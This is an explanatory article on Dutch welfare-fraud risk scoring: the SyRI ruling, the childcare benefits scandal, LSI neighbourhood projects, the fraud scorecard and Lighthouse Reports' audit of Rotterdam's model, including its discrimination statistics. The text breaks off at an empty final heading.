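# Lighthouse Reports' Suspicion Machines, SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

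## What were SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Lighthouse Reports is a non-profit newsroom that does long investigations with other media. Its series *Suspicion Machines* is about algorithms that score welfare recipients for fraud risk in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe, including one that the city of Rotterdam used. Two Dutch affairs came before it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a government system that linked data from many agencies to flag people as fraud risks. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded ruinous repayments.

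SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal were separate, though people often conflate them. The Ministry of Social Affairs was in charge of SyRI and used it in a handful of neighbourhood projects. The court that stopped it was reviewing legislation, not the treatment of any one person. The scandal was about what tax authority officials did to the parents they accused, and the tax authority had its own model, which covered a single benefit. The tax authority was also entitled to take part in SyRI projects. Both systems added up points for risk indicators, and people with high scores could not find out the reasons for them.

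### SyRI

Dutch officials were linking files to find benefit fraud long before SyRI had its own law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended the scheme, describes this history. In 2003 a group of ministries and agencies set up the LSI, a national steering group for joint anti-fraud projects. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, investigators used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014 the LSI oversaw 160 projects. Investigators used SyRI or a forerunner in 22 of them and completed 21. In 19 of those 21 they took a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", going through addresses in one area.

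SyRI's legal basis came into force on 1 January 2014, as an amendment to the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies for work and income. A decree later that year set out the details, including 17 categories of data that SyRI could use: work, fines and other sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance history, education, pensions, reintegration duties, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and health insurance. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that fell outside the list.

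A SyRI project went through these steps:

1. Two or more eligible bodies, such as a municipality, the employee insurance agency and the tax authority, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to apply SyRI. They had to name the data, the indicators and the risk model. The LSI advised the minister, who announced the start in the Government Gazette.
2. A processor, the Benefits Intelligence Agency, merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes.
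3. Software checked the coded file against the risk model. Each indicator carried points, more of them the less probable the circumstance was, and a total that reached a preset cut-off produced a "potential hit".
4. The processor decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the Social Affairs Inspectorate, who looked for false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation.
5. For each remaining person or company the minister sent a risk report to the agencies in the alliance. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

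In a typical discrepancy, someone drew social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as a married person. An agency could not impose a sanction based on a risk report alone, but nobody had to tell the person that the report existed. People learned of it if an investigation followed, or if they thought to ask whether they were in the register.

After 2014 the ministry launched five SyRI projects, including two in Rotterdam (one in the Afrikaander neighbourhood, the other in Bloemhof and Hillesluis) and one in Schalkwijk, Haarlem. At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Rotterdam withdrew in 2019, while the lawsuit was pending.

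That lawsuit began in March 2018. The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups (Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First), an umbrella body for independent psychotherapy practices, the national council of benefit clients, and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported them in a submission to the court.

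### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only on a legal basis, for one of the aims the article lists, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The Convention is a Council of Europe treaty, though some reports wrongly call it European Union law. In applying Article 8, the judges drew on principles from EU data protection law (transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation), but they did not rule on whether SyRI broke the EU's data protection regulation.

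The Hague District Court accepted much of the State's argument. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. When the claimants objected that SyRI had produced little, the court answered that the State did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI was effective. The legislation failed at the last step of the court's analysis because the court found no fair balance between the law's purpose and the intrusion it allowed.

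The judges gave the most weight to SyRI's secrecy. The State refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because, it said, citizens might then adjust their behaviour. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree, while the claimants feared it was a self-learning system, and the judges could not check either account. They assumed that the ministry was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or know that officials had handled their data properly, without knowing which indicators the model used.

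The safeguards were also weak. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The minister did not have to follow the LSI's advice, and the LSI's members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The court's finding on discrimination was narrower than later accounts suggest. The claimants, supported by the FNV and Alston, argued that SyRI stigmatised whole neighbourhoods. They said that investigators who search harder in an area with a bad reputation will find more there, which makes the reputation worse, even for residents about whom nobody ever filed a report. The judges held that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily unlawful in itself. But they found a risk that SyRI would inadvertently make links based on bias, such as bias relating to lower socio-economic status or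 an immigration background. Because the model was secret, they could not tell whether the State had neutralised that risk. The judgment therefore leaves open whether SyRI treated migrants or poor people worse.

The ruling also left a good deal lawful. The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and the SyRI chapter of the decree had no binding effect, but Section 64, which lets agencies form alliances and share data to fight fraud, stayed in force. Joint projects much like SyRI continued after the ruling. Under the ruling, risk profiling as such was not contrary to Article 8. The judges rejected the claimants' demand that the State publish the risk models of two projects, and referred them to the administrative courts for that. They also rejected the demand that the State destroy all the data it had collected.

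### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs since 2005 through a benefit that the tax authority administers. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit could cover up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority paid in advance and worked out the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents could end up owing it money without having done anything wrong.

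An all-or-nothing rule turned such debts into disasters. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or a parent had paid the compulsory personal contribution late or only in part, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all further benefits. The bill easily reached tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters, and who owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, were also labelled by default, without any check, as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence". This label took away their right to repay in instalments. Poorer parents had received more and therefore owed more. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

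Officials picked out parents in several ways, including, from 2013, a self-learning algorithm called the risk classification model. Developers had built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model scored each application on several dozen factors, giving a higher risk score to those that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring went to a civil servant, who saw the score but not the reasons for it, and the tax authority suspended payment during the review.

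One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The government told Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor. That seems wrong, since applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher for that reason, even if the model treated all foreign nationalities alike. Whether this was ethnic profiling is more debatable. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority discriminated by nationality, but could not establish that it had processed data on ethnicity. In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, its Q&A about the report, Amnesty argues that it was ethnic profiling because nationality can be part of ethnicity.

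Officials also used nationality in investigations that involved no model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A team known as CAF manually investigated groups, typically all the parents who used a childcare agency it suspected. The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the FSV, of people it associated with fraud.

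The affair became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. It admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to come under investigation.

### How many parents?

Accounts of the scandal put the number of victims at "over 20,000" or "nearly 35,000". Both figures are consistent with a count that kept rising as the government worked through the applications. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024), an October letter to parliament, put the number of recognised victims at 37,700. State secretary Sandra Palmen's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that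 by 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had registered and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The 42,000 from 2021 is not comparable with the 43,753, because it includes parents whom assessors later turned down.

The count may still rise slightly, because at the end of 2025 about 360 parents were waiting for an assessment and about 2,200 open objections concerned whether a parent was a victim. The count covers only parents who had claimed the benefit; children and former partners have separate schemes. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award from the main assessment is about €40,400.

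Whether the number is too high is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The disputed cases involve "non-response", where the tax authority had cut off parents for not answering its letters. When it could not later show that it had sent those letters, assessors could count this in the parents' favour. Palmen rejected the report in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Officials would have to repeat every parent's entire assessment to settle the question, which she refused to do. She also could not tell parliament how many parents were recognised because of non-response, since nobody had recorded it as a separate ground. The figure of 43,753 is therefore a reliable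 count of the people the state has recognised, under a scheme it meant to be generous, but less reliable as a count of those it wronged.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

The tax authority's risk model caused less of the harm in the childcare benefits scandal than the scandal's reputation as an AI disaster suggests, though nobody can say how much. Amnesty International, which had every reason to stress the algorithm, calls the model a small but important part of the affair and risk profiling one error among several. It does not know how many people the model harmed, because parents' files did not record how the tax authority had selected them. The government's compensation assessments do not show this either. To decide whether the tax authority was biased against a parent, assessors check, for example, whether it stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case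 or cut it over the slightest irregularity, but not whether a model had selected the parent.

The best numbers come from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, which opened an investigation after receiving several dozen complaints of discrimination in early 2021. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published an account of the investigation. The Institute obtained data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and in 2018, divided them into people of Dutch and of foreign descent, and compared how often each group was adversely affected by a given process.

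| Process | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CAF group investigations | 16.10 | none (cancelled) |
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| "High allowance, high risk" selection rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| FSV blacklist (estimated from a sample) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

A sixth process, which the Institute called the "calculator", had a much smaller ratio, 1.69 in 2014.

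An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the number of people selected divided by the number *not* selected. If officials pick 20 people out of 100, the chance of selection is 20% and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Suppose the model had picked 1% of parents of Dutch descent. A ratio of 8.39 would then mean that it picked 7.8% of parents of foreign descent, making them nearly eight times as likely to come under review. If it had picked 20% of the Dutch group, the same ratio would mean that it picked 68% of the other group, making them only 3.4 times as likely. For the CAF ratio of 16.10, the same two starting points give 14 times and 4 times. Even Equinet's account describes the CAF figure as almost 16 times more likely, which is close to the truth only if selection was rare.

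The Institute concluded that the figures were enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would then have to rebut in each individual complaint. The widest gap in the table is for investigations that people carried out by hand, so the unequal treatment did not depend on having an algorithm. The ratios do not show which process did the most damage, because they do not measure how many parents each one affected. The Institute also compared people by descent alone, so the ratios cannot separate the effect of descent from that of other factors, such as income.

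The model helped decide which parents came under suspicion, but the repayment rule did most to determine how badly they were harmed. The model was still arguably important, because a high score brought a parent to the attention of officials who could then apply every other harsh rule, and it did so unequally. The tax authority also had to show that the money it recovered covered the cost of its detection methods, which gave it a reason to keep finding fraud. But if the same model had been used with a milder rule, a parent with a missing signature would have received a letter asking for it. If parents had instead been chosen by lot under the same repayment rule, it would still have ruined families, though different ones.

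The parliamentary inquiry that followed spread the blame further, to all three branches of government. Its report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and law"), draws on 40 public hearings and covers fraud policy across social security and benefits. The committee found that cabinet and parliament had made bad laws and failed to repair them, the agencies carrying them out had acted unlawfully, and administrative judges had known of the devastating results and offered no protection. The law had stopped distinguishing mistakes from fraud, while fines rose. Budget cuts, and business cases that counted on recovered money, had pushed agencies to look for fraud even where there was none. The committee also faulted how agencies used data. They had shared it on a massive scale, passed on risk scores they could not substantiate, and violated the rights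 to privacy and equal treatment. Journalists and members of parliament, it found, had helped drive the demand for a tough fraud policy. In its view, the patterns behind these failures were still in place in 2024.

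## How did the two cases lead Lighthouse to other Dutch scoring systems?

Dutch municipalities had been scoring benefit recipients for years before Lighthouse investigated the practice, and other journalists reported on it first. In April 2018, a month after the SyRI lawsuit began, the newspaper NRC reported that several councils used algorithms to predict benefit fraud. Dutch News' English summary, *Dutch councils use algorithms to identify potential social security fraudsters* (2018), mentions Lekstroom in Utrecht province among them. The state secretary at the Ministry of Social Affairs told parliament that these councils were doing what they had to do, and favoured data-driven enforcement within the law (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2018).

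In February 2021, a month after the cabinet resigned, the public broadcaster NOS and the regional broadcasters found that at least 25 municipalities profiled their residents. According to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents*, Nissewaard, Brielle, Deventer and Goirle made risk profiles of people on social assistance. Anton Ekker, the lawyer who had won the SyRI case, told NOS that the cabinet had promised there would be no new benefits affair, but that nobody had a clear picture of what municipalities were doing.

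Lighthouse set out to get the documents and calculations behind such scores. Its two main Dutch investigations of 2022 were about a spreadsheet that many municipalities shared and a national programme of neighbourhood checks.

### The fraud scorecard

In June 2022 Lighthouse, NRC and Argos, an investigative programme of the broadcaster VPRO, published their findings on the fraud scorecard (*fraudescorekaart*), a spreadsheet and script for rating benefit recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, the employment agency UWV made the scorecard available nationally more than two decades ago, and over a hundred municipalities used it on hundreds of thousands of people. The number was 158 municipalities from 2004 on, according to *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt*, a report by FNV, the union federation that had joined the SyRI lawsuit.

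The reporters spent four months on freedom-of-information requests, obtained the scorecard and reconstructed its calculations. The scorecard produced separate scores for different kinds of fraud, such as undeclared work, hidden assets and living with an undeclared partner. Its indicators included working as a taxi driver, living in a low-income neighbourhood and level of education. Lighthouse found no scientific evidence for the choice of indicators or their weights. Some indicators, such as "risk neighbourhood", depended on subjective judgement. Nobody had externally validated the scorecard by checking whether people with high scores committed more fraud than people with low ones.

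People with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits. Lighthouse and VPRO interviewed Tamara, a young woman in Horst aan de Maas whom officials had often checked and visited. When she filled in the scorecard herself, she got a high score, partly because of her debts. The reporters could not establish what score the municipality had given her, but her treatment closely matched its protocol for high scores. The FNV used Lighthouse's online reconstruction to collect more cases, and 165 people responded. Of the 160 who answered the question, 90 thought their score had led to extra checks. This is weak evidence of how common such checks were, because the respondents were volunteers and had calculated their own scores.

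Municipalities phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020. Internal emails that Lighthouse obtained show that officials did so because they worried how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal. The FNV attributes the decision to a warning from the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG) after the SyRI ruling, and both explanations can be true. Neither Lighthouse nor the FNV reports that officials dropped the scorecard because they had tested it and found that it did not work.

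This may help explain why the same calculation remained in use under another name. Five municipalities near Utrecht kept using DPS-Matrix, separate software with an identical scoring algorithm. NRC and VPRO traced the original developers, who confirmed that the algorithms were the same. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, names the five as Nieuwegein, Lopik, Houten, IJsselstein and Veenendaal. The first four said the DPS-Matrix spreadsheet never decided who got a benefit, only who went through the regular procedure and who went through a shorter one.

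A Lekstroom policy plan from February 2022, quoted in the local dossier *Gemeenten overtreden bewust de privacywet* (2022), describes that procedure. After talking to an applicant, an employee filled in a questionnaire. Low-risk applications were processed faster, while high-risk ones got a full investigation. From 2017 to 2021 the matrix rated 81% of applications low risk and 19% high risk. The plan concluded that the method had proved its worth and should continue. But the percentages show only how many applications received each rating. To know whether the ratings were accurate, Lekstroom would have needed to compare how many applicants in each group had broken the rules.

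After the reporters approached them, four of the five municipalities said they would stop using the scorecard. In 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave all five two months to explain themselves. According to the authority's annual report for that year, as summarised in Security Management's *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht*, some municipalities had used the scorecard unlawfully and despite knowing better.

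### *The Algorithm Addiction*

Lighthouse connects its second investigation to the childcare benefits scandal. *The Algorithm Addiction*, from December 2022, explains that "in the wake of the political scandal" Lighthouse sent a freedom-of-information request to Utrecht, one of the country's most progressive cities, to ask whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. Utrecht answered that it did not do so across the city, but did in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood on the northern outskirts.

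The Overvecht documents showed that the benefit authorities, the tax authority and the employment agency were also taking part. The project was an LSI project, one of the joint anti-fraud operations the government had been running since 2003. Lighthouse and Argos found that agencies had singled out dozens of other low-income neighbourhoods in the same way. The risk indicators included having a partner living abroad and, for single mothers, having a child while on welfare. The agencies also analysed water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts.

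Project plans mentioned a "risk model" that the benefits authority used to flag addresses. Lighthouse later confirmed that this was the risk classification model from the childcare benefits scandal. The ministers acknowledged this in the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), a letter to parliament of 26 January. They said the risk score was one of several factors used to choose addresses, and only until mid-July 2020. They accepted that people investigated in LSI projects might later have turned out to be victims of the scandal, but said they had seen no sign that officials had picked out those parents as a group.

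The LSI's minutes, which the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2020) released, show how its members reacted to the two cases. In June 2020 they ended a project to develop SyRI further because the court had removed its legal basis. At the same meeting they extended seven other projects, including Overvecht, by six months because of the pandemic. In December 2020 the ministry reported on interviews with the agencies that had used SyRI. All of them saw value in a new risk instrument, and some wanted SyRI restarted. The minutes of a discussion about a map of fraud risks by neighbourhood record a warning against repeating what had happened with SyRI. The labour inspectorate also asked what the childcare benefits scandal meant for them. In October 2021 UWV objected that the plan for a project in Venlo gave the appearance of ethnic profiling. A week later the LSI's preparatory group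 decided that there was none.

### Was an LSI project SyRI under another name?

Tijmen Wisman chairs Platform Burgerrechten, one of the SyRI claimants. He told Lighthouse that after the ruling "these practices simply continued". Lighthouse wrote that the government had kept using a "slightly adapted SyRI". The ministers denied this. They argued that in SyRI, agencies pooled their data to detect suspicious cases, while in an LSI project each agency brought cases it already considered suspicious, and people then discussed them. They called this human work, "not an automated process".

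| Step | SyRI | LSI neighbourhood project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | Agencies applied to the minister, who announced the project publicly | The municipality proposed it after an analysis of neighbourhood statistics, and a regional anti-fraud platform approved it |
| Finding suspicious cases | A processor merged the agencies' files and software scored them | Each agency selected addresses by its own criteria and uploaded them to its own folder |
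| Narrowing them down | The software picked out cases above a points threshold | The municipal project leader listed addresses in which at least two agencies had an interest |
| Human review | Inspectorate analysts removed false positives | The agencies discussed each address at a "case table" and decided what to do |
| Keeping the data | A risk report could stay in a register for two years | The partners deleted personal data within four weeks of the project's end |
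| Legal basis | Section 65 of the SUWI Act, now without effect | Section 64, still in force |

The ministers were right that the LSI lacked SyRI's central step, the merging of everyone's files before anyone was under suspicion, so "slightly adapted" understates the difference. But their claim that the process was not automated applies only to the discussion at the case table. Before that, each agency could choose addresses with any model it liked, so software could be the reason an address was discussed. Until July 2020, the benefits authority used scores from a self-learning algorithm.

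Wisman objected to SyRI mainly because it linked the data of unsuspecting citizens, putting them under opaque surveillance on a massive scale. According to the ministers, the LSI linked less data because agencies shared only addresses they had already flagged. But residents of LSI neighbourhoods had little more chance than people in SyRI's files of learning how the state had selected them. Even the agencies could not see each other's files before the discussion, although a privacy assessment template from Rijksoverheid (2022) made them jointly responsible for the data they processed together.

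Lighthouse's subheading, that SyRI "resurfaces in the Netherlands despite ban", is misleading in another way, because the LSI was older than SyRI and had never stopped. The LSI was also far bigger, with about 170 member municipalities by January 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) counts only two completed SyRI projects in that system's first five years. The judgment ended SyRI, which was arguably the more intrusive programme, but left the LSI in place.

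Officials and residents also described home visits differently. The ministers called them a last resort that required the resident's consent. A mother of three in Zaandam, where an LSI project targeted a single apartment building, told Lighthouse that inspectors barged in, told her to cooperate or risk losing her benefits, went through the laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair. If her account is accurate, any consent she gave was under pressure.

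### The review and the regional series

Carola Schouten, the minister for poverty policy, responded to the findings by announcing an external review of how the LSI worked. Two studies followed, but only the one by the research firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners could have been a response to the reporting. The firms examined whether the safeguards for privacy and against discrimination worked in practice. The consultancy Berenschot had begun the other study, an evaluation of the LSI, on 1 December 2022, almost three weeks before the story came out, because the partners' agreement required one every five years.

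The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Evaluatie LSI 2023* (2023), a set of memos to the ministers, says that NRC and Argos had drawn an "unjustified link" between SyRI and the LSI, because the LSI worked "in a completely different way". The memos also mention freedom-of-information requests from Argos, Lighthouse and others since August 2021.

Meanwhile Lighthouse took the investigation to the provinces in a series called *Automating Distrust*. With the newspaper De Limburger, the broadcaster Omroep Brabant and the newsroom Bureau Spotlight, it sent freedom-of-information requests to 21 municipalities and produced nearly 20 stories over 12 months. The national site Follow the Money joined as a partner. Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) sums up the results:

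- In Kerkrade, officials targeted neighbourhoods with many welfare recipients. One indicator for house checks was being a single mother on welfare whose child's father was unknown.
- Venlo shared data about migrant workers with government agencies over its own data protection officer's criticism. Internal documents called ignoring privacy law a "political decision".
- A Veenendaal project profiled residents by family relations, water use and age, among other things. Investigators looking into Fatima, a young woman with multiple sclerosis, wrote of "last names that make me wonder". The city stopped her welfare because it believed she lived with her parents, though she was entitled to benefits either way.
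- Breda's poorest neighbourhood, Hoge Vucht, had been the subject of at least six profiling projects.

Some of these projects had nothing to do with benefits. In Brabant, officials tried to predict which businesses were involved in organised crime, and could flag one for having too few Google reviews. Reports on the province's checks recorded only a misplaced fire extinguisher and a blocked emergency exit.

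The series also showed that some people inside the government agreed with the SyRI claimants that neighbourhood searches were self-confirming. One data protection officer had given colleagues much the same warning.

### Was the halt temporary or final?

The November 2023 halt was temporary, but it became final in May 2025. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), dated 20 November, the ministers said that the LSI would start no new neighbourhood projects until it had finished a joint privacy assessment, which they hoped to have in early 2024. Projects already under way would continue. Lighthouse overstated this decision when it wrote that, after months of reporting, the government had announced a halt to "all" neighbourhood-oriented projects. Follow the Money's headline, which called the method "temporarily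 halted", was more accurate.

A year later, after the last neighbourhood projects had finished, the minister reported the external review's findings in *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024). The researchers found that the partners were well aware of the risk of discrimination but had not addressed it in their working instructions. No one monitored whether the selection criteria flagged some groups disproportionately. The agencies also knew too little about how their partners chose whom to report.

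The final decision came on 19 May 2025. According to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), too few partners supported continuing, and they had reconsidered whether the fight against abuse needed to take place in neighbourhoods. The LSI changed its name to LSN, partly because the old name had bad associations. It still plans joint projects based on shared data, now organised by theme. One theme under consideration is migrant workers.

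It is hard to say how much of this Lighthouse caused. Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 one credits journalists, and the privacy problem predated the reporting. The tax and benefits authorities had stayed out of new LSI projects since July 2021, because the finance ministry's data protection officer wanted an assessment of the LSI as a whole. But Schouten announced a review in response to the findings, and it confirmed some of the critics' main complaints.

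### The State Commission's advice

In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government had set up partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, asked for a much broader stop. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), it wanted the government to suspend data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until there were safeguards. It also criticised neighbourhood-based enforcement, and complained that politicians treated each scandal as an isolated incident instead of asking whether profiling was acceptable at all.

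The commission's final report followed in June. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the commission wants agencies to stop such profiling and either check everyone or draw random samples without filtering people first. An agency that still wants to profile should first show that this is necessary and proportionate, and test whether it discriminates. Random checks would remove the selection bias in both Dutch cases, though they would probably find less fraud per check than a profile that worked. The commission acknowledged that stopping would have major consequences for government agencies, but argued that scandals were also expensive.

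Cursor reports a government response on only one system. DUO, the student finance agency, had disproportionately targeted students with a migration background and is now building a new system to detect misuse of grants. Education minister Rianne Letschert said the new system would undergo an independent review before use.

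## What part did the two cases play in the audits of Rotterdam and Amsterdam?

Rotterdam became the focus of *Suspicion Machines* in March 2023 mainly because it gave Lighthouse access. The reporters had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam's system was not especially new, but of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The two national cases may have made officials more willing to share information, but that is a guess. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said Rotterdam wanted to be transparent and to learn from outsiders.

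Rotterdam first disclosed source code and documents voluntarily, which allowed only the partial audit in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, a 2021 story with VPRO. In autumn 2022, facing possible court action, the city agreed to hand over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but then accidentally included them, without names or postcodes, in a web file that charted each variable. Lighthouse kept the data for its analysis and promised to delete them after publication.

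### The Rotterdam model

The consultancy Accenture built the first version, which the city began using in 2017 and took over in 2018. The developers trained it on the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, and the data did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

The model used 315 variables to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. It was a "gradient boosting machine" made of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person that ended in a value. Every new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combined all the values into the score. Each answer determined the next question, so the same change, such as a different gender, could raise one person's score and lower another's.

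Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score, and those in the top tenth could be investigated. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 people from the list each year. Some had to show bank statements, and inspectors visited others at home.

Fifty-four of the variables were caseworkers' personal judgements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which first appeared in WIRED. The model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as its opposite.

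The article also shows how small differences added up. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th on a list where 30,000th was the riskiest. Changing the sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134 places, being single after a long relationship added 3,267, and having trouble paying bills added 1,959. With all these changes, the same person ranked 28,717th, in the riskiest tenth, which began at 27,000. The places are approximate because Lighthouse did not have everyone's real score and simulated the list from the average and spread that the city gave it.

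### How the scandal entered the tests

Lighthouse Reports tested all 315 variables. According to its methodology, it concentrated on variables related to groups that Dutch equal treatment law protects and on variables that mattered in the Dutch debate about welfare and profiling. For the debate, it cites the childcare benefits scandal, after which critics attacked the tax authority's model for using income and nationality. Lighthouse states no clearer influence of the scandal on the audit.

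Lighthouse took the tests themselves from the academic debate that followed *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica into software that predicted reoffending. Rotterdam's code contained a similar test, but the city told Lighthouse it had never run it. Tijmen Wisman, who chairs one of the groups that brought the SyRI case, was among the experts who reviewed the audit's design.

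The simpler test was statistical parity, which asks whether two groups have the same chance of a high-risk label:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that the model rates someone as high risk, and G is the group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The vertical bar means "given that". If the two sides differ, the model flags one group more often, but the reason could be something else that differs between the groups, such as age. Controlled statistical parity therefore holds the other characteristics, C, equal:

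P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

For the controlled test for gender, Lighthouse made two copies of the training data and changed only the gender, so that everyone in one copy was a man and everyone in the other was a woman. It then scored both copies with the model. The threshold for high risk was the score that 10% of people in the original data exceeded. In the all-women copy, 11.3% of people exceeded it, or 1.13 times the baseline. In the all-men copy, 9% did, or 0.90 times the baseline. The model was therefore about 25% more likely to flag a person as high risk if they were recorded as a woman than if they were recorded as a man.

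### What the audit found

Language made a larger difference than gender. About 20 variables concerned language, including whether someone had met the Dutch language requirement for welfare recipients. When Lighthouse changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin. Turkish speakers, for example, were underrepresented in the high-risk group, as were Dutch speakers.

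The two tests gave very different results for parents. In the simple test, parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When Lighthouse changed only parenthood, and gave everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to have, such as a past relationship.

Combining traits produced the most striking result. Lighthouse edited two copies of the data so that everyone in one was a migrant mother and everyone in the other was a single Dutch man. The model was more than five times as likely to flag the migrant mothers, and put over 26% of them above the threshold. Lighthouse built its profiles partly from traits that it already knew raised the score, and compared them with their opposites, so the result does not mean that the average migrant mother in Rotterdam was five times as likely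 to come under suspicion as the average Dutch man.

Lighthouse could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups, because Rotterdam would not say which people in the training data had broken the rules. If young people broke the rules more often, an accurate model would flag more of them, and both parity tests would still count that as a disparity. Even with that information, the answer would have been uncertain, since investigators find more violations in groups they investigate more.

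The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of the city's recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important variable, and being young raised a person's score.

To check its results, Lighthouse repeated the tests on artificial data with similar patterns. The repeat tests confirmed most results, but the gender result was mixed. In the simple test, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, while in the controlled test, being a woman still raised the score. The audit is therefore good evidence that the model penalised people for being women, but weaker evidence that it led to more women than men being investigated.

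### Was it "essentially random guessing"?

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, called the model "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam found in an internal evaluation that it was 50% better than random selection. Both judgements come from the city's own performance data. Mitchell was looking at a graph that plots, for every cut-off, the share of rule-breakers the model catches against the share of innocent people it flags. Random selection produces a diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve was only slightly above it.

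If the 50% refers to the share of selected people who had broken a rule, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%. That is better than guessing, so Mitchell's phrase is too strong, but about two in three investigations would still have found nothing wrong.

### Who stopped the Rotterdam model?

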